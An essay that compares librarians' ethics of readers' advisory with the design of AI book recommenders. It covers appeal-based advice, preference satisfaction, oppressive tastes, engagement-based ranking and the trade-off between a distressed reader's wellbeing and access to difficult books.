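# What librarians' ethics of reader guidance suggests for AI recommendation

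## How librarians and AI systems recommend books

Readers' advisory is the library service that helps people choose what to read for leisure. A readers' advisor talks with a reader about books they have liked, works out why the reader liked them, and suggests others. An AI recommender does a broadly similar job. The term covers any AI system that chooses or ranks items for a person, such as a video feed, a "you may like" list in an online bookshop, or a conversational assistant like ChatGPT.

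American libraries began to treat readers' advisory as a distinct service in the 1890s, and librarians have since developed norms about whose taste counts, what belongs on the shelf, how to label it, and what to remember about the reader afterwards. Some of these norms conflict with caring for a reader whom a book may hurt. Designers of AI recommenders face the same conflict, with far more readers and a much shorter tradition to draw on. In AI research, alignment means making a system pursue what it ought to pursue. People still dispute what a recommender ought to pursue, and the hardest question is how to weigh a person's wellbeing against their access to difficult material.

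### The advisory conversation

The Ontario Library Association's training toolkit, *Readers' Advisory Conversation* (2020), gives the example of a reader who asks for "a good book", which means John Grisham to one person and Charles Dickens to another. The request gives the advisor little information, so the advisor asks the reader to describe a book they have enjoyed and then explain what they enjoyed about it. Open questions work better here than "Do you like mysteries?", which gets a yes or a no and ends the conversation. Ferri (2015), in *Book Appeal, Literacy, and the Reader*, credits Joyce Saricks, a librarian whose manuals shaped the modern service, with making the opening question about an enjoyed book standard practice in 1989.

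Readers rarely describe what they enjoy in terms a librarian can search. They may say they couldn't put a book down, or that they love anything set in New York. The advisor's skill is translating such remarks into "appeal", the features that shape how a book reads, such as pace, mood, characters and tone. Saricks lists pacing, characterization, storyline, "frame" (setting and atmosphere) and style. Nancy Pearl, another librarian, cut the list to four "doorways" into a book: story, character, setting and language. NoveList, a database for readers' advisors, lets staff search by terms such as "relaxed pace", "haunting" or "intricately plotted".

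A subject heading describes what a book is about, not its appeal, so two novels about Afghanistan can share a heading even if no reader would like both. The toolkit's working rule, based on practice rather than measurement, is that appeal usually decides whether someone likes a book.

Readers also want different books at different times. Ferri reports that Catherine Sheldrick Ross, who interviewed avid readers over many years, found that mood strongly guided their choices. They began with what they felt like reading. A smaller study by Kami Ooi and Chern Li Liew found that mood did not matter to everyone, though life events such as a vacation did. Knowing a reader's favourite authors is therefore not enough, and the toolkit tells staff to look for the right fit "at this time in her life".

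The readers' advisor then suggests several books and briefly describes the appeal of each, whereas a reference librarian can often finish with one correct answer. A sample pitch in the toolkit presents Sarah Addison Allen's *Garden Spells* as a comforting and enchanting book that "moves along nicely", about two sisters with unusual powers. Staff should not overwhelm the reader with choices, and they should make it easy to say no, for instance by leaving the books on a table so that the reader can look them over alone and need not explain a rejection. Before the reader leaves, the advisor invites them to report back next time on what worked and what did not.

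BookMatch, the Brooklyn Public Library's online advisory service, replaces the conversation with a web form. In *Reading for Democratic Citizenship*, Lawrence (2019) describes using it to request fast-paced, character-driven horror, ideally "both scary and a bit sad". Lawrence named four favourites, including Joe Hill's *Heart-Shaped Box*, and asked for no more Joe Hill for now. A week or two later, a librarian sent ten titles with short summaries. Two that Lawrence had already heard of did not suit, but a novel by Paul Tremblay stood out. The list also included Octavia Butler's *Dawn*, a science fiction novel that the librarian flagged as outside the request. Lawrence never learned why it was included. Its inclusion needs explaining because the profession's standard view is that advisors should satisfy readers' tastes and not try to change them.

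The form also left out why Lawrence was tired of Hill. The books kept getting longer, and a first-year doctoral student had no patience for eight hundred pages. Knowing this would have helped the librarian, who could probably have learned it by asking one question in person.

Ferri takes up a more basic complaint about appeal from the library researcher Keren Dali, that the method describes the book in detail but barely describes the reader. Dali wants advisors to consider both, including the effect the reader expects from reading. For most requests, the gap leads to nothing worse than a dull book. It could matter more for someone in distress, because "haunting" and "character-driven" may fit a grieving person's request exactly without indicating that the person is grieving.

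### Ranking from behaviour

Most AI recommenders start from a record of what people did and never ask an opening question. *Towards Next-Generation LLM-based Recommender Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition, which can be pictured as a very large table with a row for every user and a column for every item. The entry $r_{ui}$ holds what happened between user $u$ and item $i$. With explicit feedback, it is a rating, such as 1 to 5. With implicit feedback, it is 1 if the person clicked or bought, and 0 if no such event is recorded.

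Nearly all of the table is blank, and the system's task is to predict the blanks. It uses a function $f(u,i\mid\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for a large set of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers to make the predictions match the known entries $\mathcal{D}$ as closely as possible:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(u,i)\in\mathcal{D}} \left(r_{ui} - f(u,i\mid\theta)\right)^2$$

If a reader gave a novel 5 and the function predicts 3, that pair adds 4 to the total error. After training, the system computes a score for each candidate item, sorts the candidates by score and shows the top of the list. (A service with millions of items usually runs a cheaper filter beforehand, so that only some hundreds or thousands of candidates get a careful score.)

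The older method, collaborative filtering, predicts what you will like by finding people with similar histories and assuming that you will like what they liked. A later method, matrix factorization, gives every user and every item a short list of numbers and predicts a high score where the two lists agree. These numbers serve roughly the same purpose as a librarian's appeal terms, but people can seldom interpret them. Wang and colleagues observe that one of the numbers may represent some attribute of the items, but it is usually unclear which one.

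Such a system would record the four favourites in Lawrence's request as four positive entries. Other people who enjoyed *Heart-Shaped Box* have probably enjoyed more Joe Hill, so the system would rank more Joe Hill near the top. This is the one thing the reader had asked not to get, but the table has no cell for recording "not for the moment". "Scary and a bit sad" might come through if enough readers with that taste have left a pattern in the data.

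Librarians and ranking systems also get different feedback from readers. In the library, readers choose whether to report back, and they give reasons. A ranking system can record every click, purchase or skip as a 0 or 1 and use it to shape the next list, but these entries leave a lot out. A 0 may mean that the person disliked the book, never saw it, or saved it for later. A 1 is also ambiguous, because someone who finished a harrowing novel in one night and slept badly for two weeks leaves the same entry as someone who loved it. Designers can collect richer signals, but which ones a recommender should learn from is disputed.

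### Requests in words

Readers can tell a conversational assistant what they want in a sentence, including mood, purpose and exceptions. One small and unusually well-explained example is the search tool on LibraNoir, an archive of the books on the German magazine *Der Spiegel*'s bestseller lists since 1961. *Wie die KI-Suche auf LibraNoir funktioniert* (Pi, 2026) describes how it works. A language model turns the reader's question into up to eight search terms. An ordinary search engine uses them to find up to 75 candidates in the archive, and the language model picks up to 16 of these. Because language models can invent books, the server checks the picks and displays at most eight, all of which exist in the archive.

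A language model still selects from a set of candidates to produce a short list, but it does so by matching descriptions of books to a description of what the reader wants, and it needs no history for that reader. Wang and colleagues write that language models have general knowledge and a capacity for reasoning that earlier recommenders lacked, but have trouble assigning precise scores to items.

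General-purpose chatbots draw on a wider and messier range of sources. Jane Friedman's *How AI is already changing book discoverability* describes a test in which Google's Gemini, asked for romantasy (romance crossed with fantasy), cited Amazon, Goodreads, Reddit, publishers, bookshops and blogs in its recommendations. In *How AI is driving more customers than social media* (2026), a marketing director at Pan Macmillan told The Bookseller that making the publisher's books visible to AI assistants is "a really high priority". An assistant's recommendations therefore rest partly on text written to sell the books.

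Libraries also have these tools. In their talk *It's Like Talking to a Good Friend*, Jones and Kemp (2026), two librarians in Greater Victoria, Canada, examine two of them. "Inspire Me", a feature of the library e-book app Libby, uses generative AI to make suggestions, and NoveList has a natural-language search. They view NoveList more favorably, which builds on its existing analysis of books and documents how it tested the tool. They complain that Libby gave libraries no way to opt out. They argue more broadly that readers trust a recommendation from a person with opinions and experience, and that libraries are among the few places still giving such recommendations free.

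The change that matters most for a reader's wellbeing is that an assistant can do more than a feed. A feed can move a book up, move it down or leave it out. An assistant can also ask a question, explain a choice, mention what a book contains, suggest something else, or decline. These are most or all of the advisor's options, but a designer may leave them unused, as in LibraNoir, which goes one way from question to list.

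Few people so far seem to choose books by asking an assistant. The best figure comes from BookNet Canada's *Canadian Book Consumer Study 2025*, which surveyed 1,979 English-speaking adults in July and December 2025, including 976 book buyers. Only 3% of the buyers had become aware of the book they bought through an AI tool, compared with 22% through a recommendation or review. The AI figure for library borrowers was 0%. In Written Word Media's *2026 Reader Survey*, 71% of 3,589 respondents did not use AI tools to find or research books, 21% were interested but had not tried them, 7% used them occasionally and under 1% used them regularly. These respondents all subscribe to the firm's book-promotion emails, so they already receive suggestions and are a poor guide to other readers. In Scribd's *The 2026 State of Reading Report* (2025), which surveyed over 1,600 American subscribers to digital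 books, the top source of new books was people the reader knows.

These numbers could soon be out of date. Pew Research Center figures in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) show that 49% of American adults now use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. The online bookshop Fox & Fable told The Bookseller that visits from ChatGPT had risen 400% in a month, though the shop is a year old and gave no absolute count. The surveys also measure only chatbot use, not the influence of the ranking systems that choose much of what a visitor to Amazon sees. In Written Word Media's sample, 68% named Amazon as a place where they most often find books.

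### Wellbeing and difficult material

Wellbeing can mean at least three things here, and a book can move them in different directions. The first is mood, or how the reader feels during the book and that evening. The second is symptoms, such as those of depression or post-traumatic stress, which a clinician would track over weeks. The third and broadest is a life that goes well by the reader's own standards, which includes whatever they care about on reflection, such as understanding a parent or facing something they have avoided. A novel about a death might spoil the evening, leave symptoms unchanged, and still be a book the reader is glad for years to have read. A comforting novel might do the reverse. Since 86% of Written Word Media's respondents read to relax and 67% to escape, a recommender optimized for mood would please many people much of the time, but it would fail readers who want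 a book to unsettle them.

Difficult material means works that portray suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, abuse, violence, sex or hatred, or that many readers find distressing for some other reason. Calling a work difficult is not a judgement of its quality or a claim that it does harm. Much of what libraries lend fits this definition, as does everything on Lawrence's list.

A book can be both wanted and risky because the feature that draws one reader repels or hurts another. NoveList's search terms for tone include "violent", "gruesome" and "menacing", for people who want such books, while the Ontario toolkit lists violence among the elements that can limit a book's appeal. The harder case is a reader for whom the attraction and the risk have the same cause. Someone who has lost a friend to suicide may want a truthful novel about suicide because of that loss, and may find it harder to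 bear for the same reason.

### One request

Suppose a bereaved reader asks for a novel about suicide that "doesn't look away". This is a good request by the standards of the advisory desk, because it names a subject, includes something close to an appeal term, and rules out tactful books. But it leaves out who died, how and how recently, what the reader hopes to get from the novel, and whether the reader is in danger.

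A helper could supply some titles, as for any other request, and trust an adult who has said clearly what they want. The helper could first ask what the reader is looking for, which would be ordinary practice, but asking about the reader's state of mind would not be, and some people would take it as a condition of getting a book. A warning takes little effort, and although this reader already knows that the novel contains a suicide, they may not know that chapter twelve describes the method. The helper could steer the reader toward a gentler book, perhaps one about the years after a death, but the reader has more or less said in advance that they do not want that. The helper could also refuse, but that would only keep the book out of this conversation and leave the reader to look elsewhere, possibly feeling that they had asked for something shameful.

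A librarian talking with a reader in person can see the reader's face and adjust mid-sentence. A conversational assistant usually has only the reader's words, though it can ask questions. A ranking system may have only a search for "suicide novel" and three clicks, and it has to put some book at the top of the next list.

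## Satisfying a reader's taste without judging it

A librarian trained on the standard American textbooks would start by looking for novels that fit the bereaved reader's request. Since the 1980s those textbooks have taught preference satisfaction, in which the librarian finds out what a reader already likes and suggests similar books, without judging the reader's taste or trying to change it. Lawrence, the doctoral student who asked Brooklyn's librarians for sad horror novels, reconstructs this standard in detail in a 2019 dissertation and then argues against it.

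### From the reading ladder to "never apologize"

Many nineteenth-century librarians thought novels distracted people from serious reading. Some let patrons borrow two books at a time only if one was nonfiction. Others waited months before buying a popular novel, so that enthusiasm for it could cool. In 1897 the Los Angeles Public Library opened its nonfiction shelves to browsers but kept the novels behind a rail. None of this worked very well, and at the turn of the century fiction still made up 65 to 75% of library loans.

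Librarians who wanted to stock popular fiction often defended it as the bottom rung of a "reading ladder". A patron would start with mass-market novels, and the librarian would gradually lead them up to better fiction and then to history, philosophy and theology.

Lawrence dates readers' advisory from the 1920s, when large city libraries opened the first offices devoted to it. This is the more usual date, though some accounts give the 1890s. Advisors interviewed each reader, assessed their level and purpose, and drew up a personal course of study. Between 1925 and 1933 the American Library Association also published 68 ready-made courses called "Reading with a Purpose", on subjects from philosophy to interior decoration and farm life. The service was voluntary, and advisors asked about a reader's interests much as they do now, but they also had a view about what each reader should work towards.

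Libraries folded the service into their reference departments around the middle of the century, and the profession largely lost interest until 1982. That year Betty Rosenberg published *Genreflecting*, a guide to genre fiction whose "First Law of Reading" is "never apologize for your reading tastes". All seven editions up to 2013 include the law. Lawrence traces the change partly to scholars' new respect for popular culture and partly to reader-response criticism, a school of literary theory according to which readers help make a text's meaning. Ross concluded that if readers supply half the meaning, librarians should trust their choices. Lawrence and Sharpe (2024), in *Readers' advisory vs reference*, also point to the spread of chain bookstores and of the idea that the consumer is sovereign.

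### Three principles and an argument

The advisory service has no formal ethics literature, so Lawrence infers its principles from textbooks, chiefly the introductions to the seven editions of *Genreflecting*. He finds three:

- **Autonomy.** Readers have the right to decide what they read. This rules out paternalism, which means interfering with or steering someone's choice for that person's own good.
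- **Egalitarianism.** All readers and their tastes deserve equal regard. This asks more than autonomy does, because an advisor could leave a choice alone while privately thinking it a poor one. Cynthia Orr, an editor of the seventh edition, tells advisors to praise readers whenever possible.
- **The value of reading.** Reading is good, and libraries should promote it. The textbooks give various reasons, including pleasure, escape, literacy and therapeutic benefit, and an advisor need not choose among them.

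Lawrence derives two norms from these principles. "Pure preference satisfaction" requires the advisor to serve the reader's existing preferences and have no other aim for the reader. Neutrality about taste requires the advisor not to favor one idea of a good book over another, much as a liberal state stays neutral between different ideas of a good life.

He also sets out the usual case for the standard as an argument:

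1. Librarians have a duty to promote the good, which here means the act of reading.
2. The most reliable way to get people reading is to give them books they enjoy.
3. Nothing predicts what a reader will enjoy better than the preferences they have now.
4. Therefore, advisors should recommend books that they believe will satisfy the reader's current preferences.

Neither autonomy nor equality appears in these steps. The argument supports matching a reader's tastes only because matching keeps people reading, so an advisor who knew a better way to do that ought to use it. Suppose the advisor strongly suspects that a horror fan would love a certain science fiction novel. By this argument, the advisor should mention the novel, since the point is to find something the reader will enjoy. The pure version of the norm forbids mentioning it, because it departs from what the reader asked for. Lawrence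 accepts this odd result of the standard and attributes it to the commitments to autonomy and equality, which do more than the numbered argument to make the standard strict.

The claim about current preferences also depends on which preferences count. Arthur Hafner and Jennifer Sterling-Folker objected in 1993 that borrowing figures are a shallow measure of what people want from a library, since the same people may care more deeply about its civic purpose. (Designers who train AI recommenders on clicks face a similar objection.)

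It is hard to judge how well the standard works in practice, because librarians have often not followed it. In a 1996 study by Kenneth Shearer, library students went into North Carolina libraries, said they had enjoyed *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and asked for something like it. At least half got no help. Another 30% were simply given titles, and one staff member chose *A Separate Peace* because she was reading it. Only 20% met someone who tried to find out what they had liked about the book. Better training might fix this, but past library practice is still weak evidence for the standard.

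### Four ways of improving a reader

Lawrence argues in the dissertation that even advisors who know the textbooks well try to improve their readers, and identifies four forms of this habit. In *Is Contemporary Readers' Advisory Populist?* (2017), Lawrence had already looked for the habit in *Genreflecting*.

Advisors make canons, because a guide that lists only some authors directs readers toward them. *Genreflecting* lists authors mainly for their popularity, output and availability, but its sixth and seventh editions also mark award-winning books, and Orr calls an award "a good indication" of a great read. Lawrence replies that librarians who defer to a prize jury are still relying on a judgement of quality.

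Librarians who advise readers promote reading itself. Lawrence imagines someone with three free hours a day who spends two on woodworking and one on reruns of *The Golden Girls*. To become a reader, this person has to give up some time on one or the other. An advisor who hopes for that outcome thinks reading would be a better use of at least some of those hours, which is a judgement about taste in leisure, if not in books.

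They also sharpen readers' predictions about what they will enjoy. Lawrence's example is Jennifer Crusie's *Bet Me*, a romantic comedy about a man who dates a woman on a bet. NoveList describes it as upbeat, but the same plot could make a cynical book. Facts about plot and genre don't settle which it is, so somebody has to read the book to judge its tone. Advisors develop this sensitivity through practice, and they pass some of it on when they teach readers to choose for themselves.

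Finally, librarians help readers widen their tastes. Since 2015 the website Book Riot has run an annual "Read Harder" challenge of 24 tasks, such as reading a romance novel or a book published before 1850, and public libraries in New York, Seattle and elsewhere have promoted it. Neil Hollands, a librarian who writes about advising readers, says a good advisor mixes books from the middle of a reader's interests with others that allow "small stretches in new, but related, directions".

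Of these four practices, only widening taste clearly conflicts with a rule against trying to change what people like. The textbooks openly endorse promoting reading, and readers who can better predict what they will enjoy need less help satisfying their own tastes. Canon-making is easy to criticise but hard to avoid, since any list leaves something out.

The unexplained recommendation of Octavia Butler's *Dawn* could be a case of this. The librarian may have just read it, or may have wanted to introduce a horror reader to a neighbouring genre. Lawrence also noticed that white men wrote all four favourites in the request and eight of the other nine books on the list, and that the ninth also had a white author. The librarian may have felt obliged to include a book by a Black woman. If the only aim were to satisfy the reader's preferences, neither broadening the reader's taste nor diversifying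 the list would be an acceptable reason.

Saricks offers a possible defence. She wants advisors to "suggest" books rather than "recommend" them, because readers find a suggestion easier to turn down. Lawrence answers that both words describe the same act, predicting that someone will enjoy a book, and that the rest is etiquette. But he concedes that Saricks may be right about how readers react. If the old service was wrong because it pressured readers, then how easily a reader can refuse is a large part of the ethical question. *Dawn* was one of ten titles and was openly flagged as an exception. A feed that put the same novel in a row of horror titles without comment would put no more pressure on the reader, but it would hide the choice that someone had made.

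Ross defends this approach on the grounds that the reader, not the librarian, "knows best what kind of reading experience is ...". Librarians' expertise about books is still useful, because a reader can know that they want to be frightened without knowing which novel will do it. But that expertise does not entitle librarians to decide that the reader should want something else. Orr adds that trying to elevate people's tastes does not work.

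### Tastes shaped by prejudice

Lawrence's hardest case for the standard is an invented patron, Sarah, who reads historical romance and enjoys a story less if its protagonists are not white. Should a librarian who knows this for certain treat the preference like any other when suggesting books?

Under the standard, the answer is yes, because Sarah will read more if she gets what she likes, and the advisor may not judge her taste. It would also be easy, because people of color wrote 7.8% of the romances from leading publishers in 2016 and 6.2% in 2017, according to a survey by the booksellers Lea and Bea Koch.

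Lawrence thinks this answer is wrong because Sarah's taste is, in his term, "oppressive". It presents some people as unworthy subjects for a story and helps to sustain their unequal treatment. Sarah need not hold racist beliefs, since tastes can conflict with beliefs. The philosopher A.W. Eaton, whose work Lawrence draws on, thinks women ought not to wear high heels but regularly wears them. In his dissertation, *On the problem of oppressive tastes in the public library*, Lawrence (2020) argues that oppressive tastes distort people's judgement of their fellow citizens' credibility and worth. He gives the example of a man at a town meeting who is so bothered by a speaker's vocal tremor that he fails to take in what she says.

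Lawrence proposes a mild remedy. He adds social justice to the three existing principles and asks the advisor to include a few books with more diverse characters among the ones Sarah wants, without steering her away from romance or withholding anything. He answers the objection that her taste will not change by saying that repeated exposure may shift it over time, a claim he says needs testing with actual readers. He adds that if her taste cannot change, at least nobody is coercing her. This second reply gives up much of the point of the policy, though Lawrence notes that librarians would still get to know books they had neglected.

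Duncan Smith, a co-founder of NoveList, defended this standard on political grounds. He argued that advisors should not speculate about which books serve the highest purpose, because such judgements "are inappropriate for a democratic society". Bill Crowley, another scholar of the service, pointed out that advisors judge quality every day, such as when they compile a list of "best bets". Their practice is inconsistent with Smith's standard, but he could still be right about what they should do. Smith and Lawrence both appeal to democracy but disagree about what it requires. Smith thinks it means that officials do not rank citizens' tastes. Lawrence thinks it also requires citizens who can listen to one another, and that a public library may work toward this. Smith's position has the advantage that a librarian can follow it without deciding which tastes are oppressive. Hollands favours small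 stretches beyond a reader's usual taste, but also warns against pushing diversity on readers who need something else from a story at that moment.

Lawrence's later work makes the remedy look harder to apply. *The trouble with diverse books, part I* (2020) argues that "diverse books" has no unified definition and that the usual philosophical analysis will not produce one. Its sequel, *The trouble with diverse books, part II* (2020), treats the term as fundamentally political. An advisor who wants to add "a few diverse titles" therefore has to take a position on what counts as diverse.

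A more basic challenge is that what publishers offer shapes readers' tastes. Lawrence (2023), in *Of acquisitions and interference*, criticises the idea that readers are free so long as nobody intentionally interferes with their choices. Richard So and Gus Wezerek examined 7,124 works of fiction that major American publishers released between 1950 and 2018 and found that white authors had written 95% of them. One cause may be the "comp", an earlier book that an editor cites to show that a new manuscript will sell. Laura McGrath found that writers of color had written only 22 of the 500 most-cited comps. Faithfully satisfying readers' tastes can therefore reproduce publishers' past choices. But all tastes have a history, and that does not entitle a librarian to override them. Lawrence's evidence makes a stronger case for changing what publishers offer.

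### Reading as practice for citizenship

Lawrence proposes that advisory work become a form of aesthetic education instead of preference satisfaction. The advisor would look for books likely to absorb a reader fully, whether or not they match the reader's current tastes, and the library would help readers discuss them in book clubs, catalogue reviews and online groups. The idea comes from Louise Rosenblatt, a theorist of reading who thought that arguing about literature prepares people for democratic life. Readers have to explain a strong reaction to someone who did not share it, go back to the text for evidence, and sometimes change their minds. Under this proposal, an advisor could try to change a reader's taste only if it got in the way of these discussions.

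Lawrence saw something like this while teaching *Hold Me*, a romance by Courtney Milan whose hero at first treats the heroine with sexist condescension. The students disagreed about whether he had earned his happy ending. One compared him to Mr. Darcy, which won over several others, and the discussion moved on to what people should require of offenders before forgiving them. This evidence comes from a single class, described by the teacher who proposed the model, and nobody measured whether the class made the students better citizens. Unlike library patrons, the students also had to read the book and come to discuss it.

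In the wider dispute over library neutrality, HxLibraries' *A librarian, a priest, and a prison warden walk into a bar* objects to "soulcraft", its word for library work that sets out to shape patrons' values and beliefs. That objection applies to aesthetic education as a whole, since its stated purpose is to cultivate civic virtue. Foderaro takes a middle position in *On impersonal justice*, drawing on the philosopher Simone Weil to argue that libraries can remain neutral and still commit themselves to social causes. Lawrence has not settled the matter either. Rutgers University, where he teaches, lists among his research questions when, if ever, anyone should try to change another person's reading tastes.

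### The reader a book may hurt

In this debate, people justify departing from a reader's preferences by appealing to literary quality, breadth of reading or the good of other citizens. Hardly anyone mentions that a book might harm the reader who wants it. Under Lawrence's version of the autonomy principle, advisors should not interfere in "non-injurious" decisions, but Lawrence puts this qualification in a parenthesis and does not elaborate on it.

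One reason may be that advisory work has a reputation for low stakes. Lawrence notes that writers on reference ethics have argued about patrons who ask for bomb-making instructions, while writers on readers' advisory have worried about romance novels and series fiction. Lawrence and Sharpe separate the two services by how the person expects to read, either to take away information or to live through the experience of the work. The bereaved reader who wants that experience from a truthful novel about suicide is making an advisory request, which falls under the part of librarianship whose writers have thought least about danger.

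Another obstacle is the belief that nobody can know a book's effect on a reader in advance. The library scholar Emily Knox argues that librarians assume this when they support intellectual freedom, the right to seek and receive ideas from all points of view without restriction. Lawrence relies on the same assumption when he declines to justify diverse books by claiming that they increase empathy. Applied strictly, it would also rule out caution about a distressing book. Yet advisors constantly predict effects. When they call a novel "haunting", they are predicting how it will feel to read. They could consistently say that a book's influence on someone's character is unpredictable, but that its effects on how they feel while reading, including distress, are much less so.

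Aesthetic education does not fill the gap. The advisor considers a reader's background and capabilities, but only to find a book the reader can respond to fully. Unsettling works also count as valuable under this approach, but it offers no guidance on who might be unable to bear them. The advisor is justified in responding to Sarah's taste because it harms others, but the bereaved reader's request could harm only the reader, if anyone.

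Under the standard, an advisor should not lecture this reader or quietly substitute a gentler book. The advisor should find several unsparing novels and describe how each one reads. If the reader then mentions that they have barely slept since the funeral, the standard's principles don't settle whether the advisor should change the list.

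## Clicks, stated wishes and considered judgement

A librarian can work out what would count as a good suggestion while talking to the reader, but the designer of an AI recommender has to decide beforehand, because the system needs a number to maximise. There are four main candidates, and each can easily favour a different book for the same reader. Suppose someone asks for a short, cheerful book but keeps opening serial-killer novels at midnight. A year later, they say the best thing they read was a slow family saga they nearly abandoned. They also sleep badly whenever they read late.

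A recommender that served engagement (measured behaviour such as clicks, time spent and return visits) would offer this person more books about serial killers. If it served stated requests, it would offer short, cheerful books. If it served considered judgement, meaning what a person endorses on reflection, it would look for more sagas. If it served wellbeing, it might suggest nothing after eleven at night. The librarians' preference standard falls between stated requests and considered judgement, since advisors work from what readers say they have enjoyed.

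These targets also differ in how hard they are to measure. Every visit automatically produces engagement data, but a company gets a request only when someone types one. To learn people's considered judgement, it has to ask them later, and many won't answer. Changes in wellbeing can take weeks to show, and even then it is hard to tell which book, if any, caused them. So even a designer with no advertising to sell has a practical reason to use engagement.

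### Adding up predicted behaviour

Large feeds usually rank items by a weighted sum of predicted behaviours:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_{k} w_k\,\hat{p}_k(u,i)$$

As before, $u$ is the person and $i$ the item, while $k$ indexes the behaviours the company tracks. $\hat{p}_k(u,i)$ is the predicted chance that this person will do $k$ if they see the item, and the weight $w_k$ reflects how much the company cares about that behaviour. In April 2023 Twitter predicted ten behaviours, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). TikTok reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

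The predictions come from data, but people choose how to weight them. An online bookshop that tracks clicks and purchases might predict that 30% of visitors will click on one novel and 2% will buy it, while 10% will click on another and 5% will buy it. If a purchase counts as much as five clicks, the first novel ranks higher, with a score of 0.40 to the second's 0.35. If a purchase counts as much as ten clicks, the same predictions put the second novel ahead, by 0.60 to 0.50.

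Such systems do learn something about taste. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that Netflix would lose 16% of its engagement if it recommended titles at random, and 12% if it recommended popular ones. The estimate shows that Netflix can predict what people will watch, but because it measures only engagement, it doesn't show whether they are glad afterwards. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural data mostly record fast, emotional reactions, especially where people make many small choices in a row. This may apply more to clicking on a book's cover, which is as quick as scrolling, than to choosing a novel, which takes longer.

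### Impulse and reflection

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask what happens when a well-meaning platform treats behaviour as evidence of what people want. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could reasonably refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably welcome a refill.

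In their model a person consumes items one after another. Each item has a probability $p$ of appealing to impulse, in which case the person goes straight on to the next item without deciding anything. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to leave. While the person is still interested, each item is worth $\bar{v}$ to the reflective side on average, and after each item that interest survives with probability $q$. Once it has gone, further items are worth nothing. Every item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. For someone who visits at all, the expected number of items $T$ and the expected net benefit $S$ are

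$$E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad E[S]=\frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first fraction in each formula covers the time when the person wants to be there. The second covers the extra items they consume on impulse once they would rather leave. These extra items add to engagement and subtract from benefit.

In an invented example with $\bar{v}=1.5$, $W=1$, $q=0.8$ and no impulsive pull ($p=0$), the average visit lasts 5 items and is worth 2.5. If the platform makes its content more "moreish", Kleinberg and colleagues' word for a higher $p$, then at $p=0.5$ the visit lasts 6 items but is worth only 1.5. If the platform instead finds content that holds people's real interest for longer, raising $q$ to about 0.83, the visit also lasts 6 items but is worth 3. A platform that looks only at session length cannot tell these two cases apart.

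If the platform keeps raising $p$, visits lengthen to 7.5 items, at which point they are worth nothing. Beyond that, the reflective side stops visiting. The platform sees engagement climb steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and think it may explain why people who announce that they are deleting an account are often the heaviest users.

They don't conclude that moreish content is always bad. A gripping book can be hard to put down and worth reading. When the two qualities rise together, engagement is a good guide up to some level and a bad one beyond it, and that level is hard to find.

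The model also treats the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones, which is disputable. When people reflect on their reading, they are sometimes just embarrassed by it, and Rosenberg wrote her law against apologizing for one's tastes with such readers in mind. Someone who says they ought to read more Dickens may be happy with Grisham. Asking "Are you glad you read this?" instead of "What would you like to read more of?" partly addresses the problem. It is about a particular book the person has already read, so the answer is less likely to reflect what they think they should read.

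### Two books

Suppose a recommender can show 100 readers either of two books. If it shows book A, 60 of them start it, and 30% of those who start are glad they read it. If it shows book B, only 40 start, but 80% of them are glad.

| | Start it | Glad they read it | Start it but are not glad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book A | 60 | 18 | 42 |
| Book B | 40 | 32 | 8 |

A system that ranks by starts picks A, while one that ranks by considered judgement picks B. The weighted sum can pick either if a designer adds predicted gladness as another term. If a start counts for 1 and a glad reader for an extra $w$, book A scores $60+18w$ and book B scores $40+32w$, so B ranks first once $w$ is above about 1.4. A company that wanted to serve considered judgement could therefore keep its ranking system, but it would have to ask readers whether they were glad and collect enough answers to predict the rest.

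Among works on difficult subjects, a lurid book about a murder might resemble A. A truthful novel about suicide might resemble B, with many people put off by the description but most of those who persist glad that they did. Ranking by gladness would help the novel reach readers, but it would not protect the few who were badly upset by it, because a book could still rank high if 32 readers were glad they read it and one stopped sleeping.

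### Experiments on real feeds

Most of the evidence on replacing engagement comes from social media and news, where items are short and often political, so the results may differ for novels.

The audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues is a good measure of the gap between clicks and stated wishes. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it. Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower than the latest political tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm's political picks were also markedly angrier. Clicks were therefore a passable guide to what people said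 they wanted, except where anger drove the clicking.

The researchers also built a feed from each person's roughly twenty tweets, with the ones that person said they wanted at the top. It contained less anger and more happiness, but also fewer tweets from the other political side. Nobody used this feed, so we don't know how it would affect engagement. The result shows that stated wishes are also biased. When asked, people can turn down things because they are unpleasant, and a recommender that always followed those answers might give a low rank to a harrowing book that they would later have been glad of.

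*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examines the same gap among young adults. According to the University of Maryland's *New Findings on Stated vs Revealed Preferences in Social Media*, these users frequently consumed low-quality content although they said they preferred better. Some of that gap may again come from a wish to seem respectable, since few people tell a researcher that they prefer low-quality content.

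Serving stated requests also depends on people being able to state them. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had 400 people describe the feed they wanted on the social network Bluesky. A language model interviewed some participants about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and what would spoil it. Popowski and colleagues compare this method to the reference interview, in which a librarian treats a patron's first request as provisional. The other participants got similar instructions but revised their descriptions alone. Of the people interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the first one, and 23% had no preference. Among those who worked alone, opinion split almost evenly. The results are encouraging for conversational assistants, which can already conduct such interviews, although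 some people liked their feed less after the interview.

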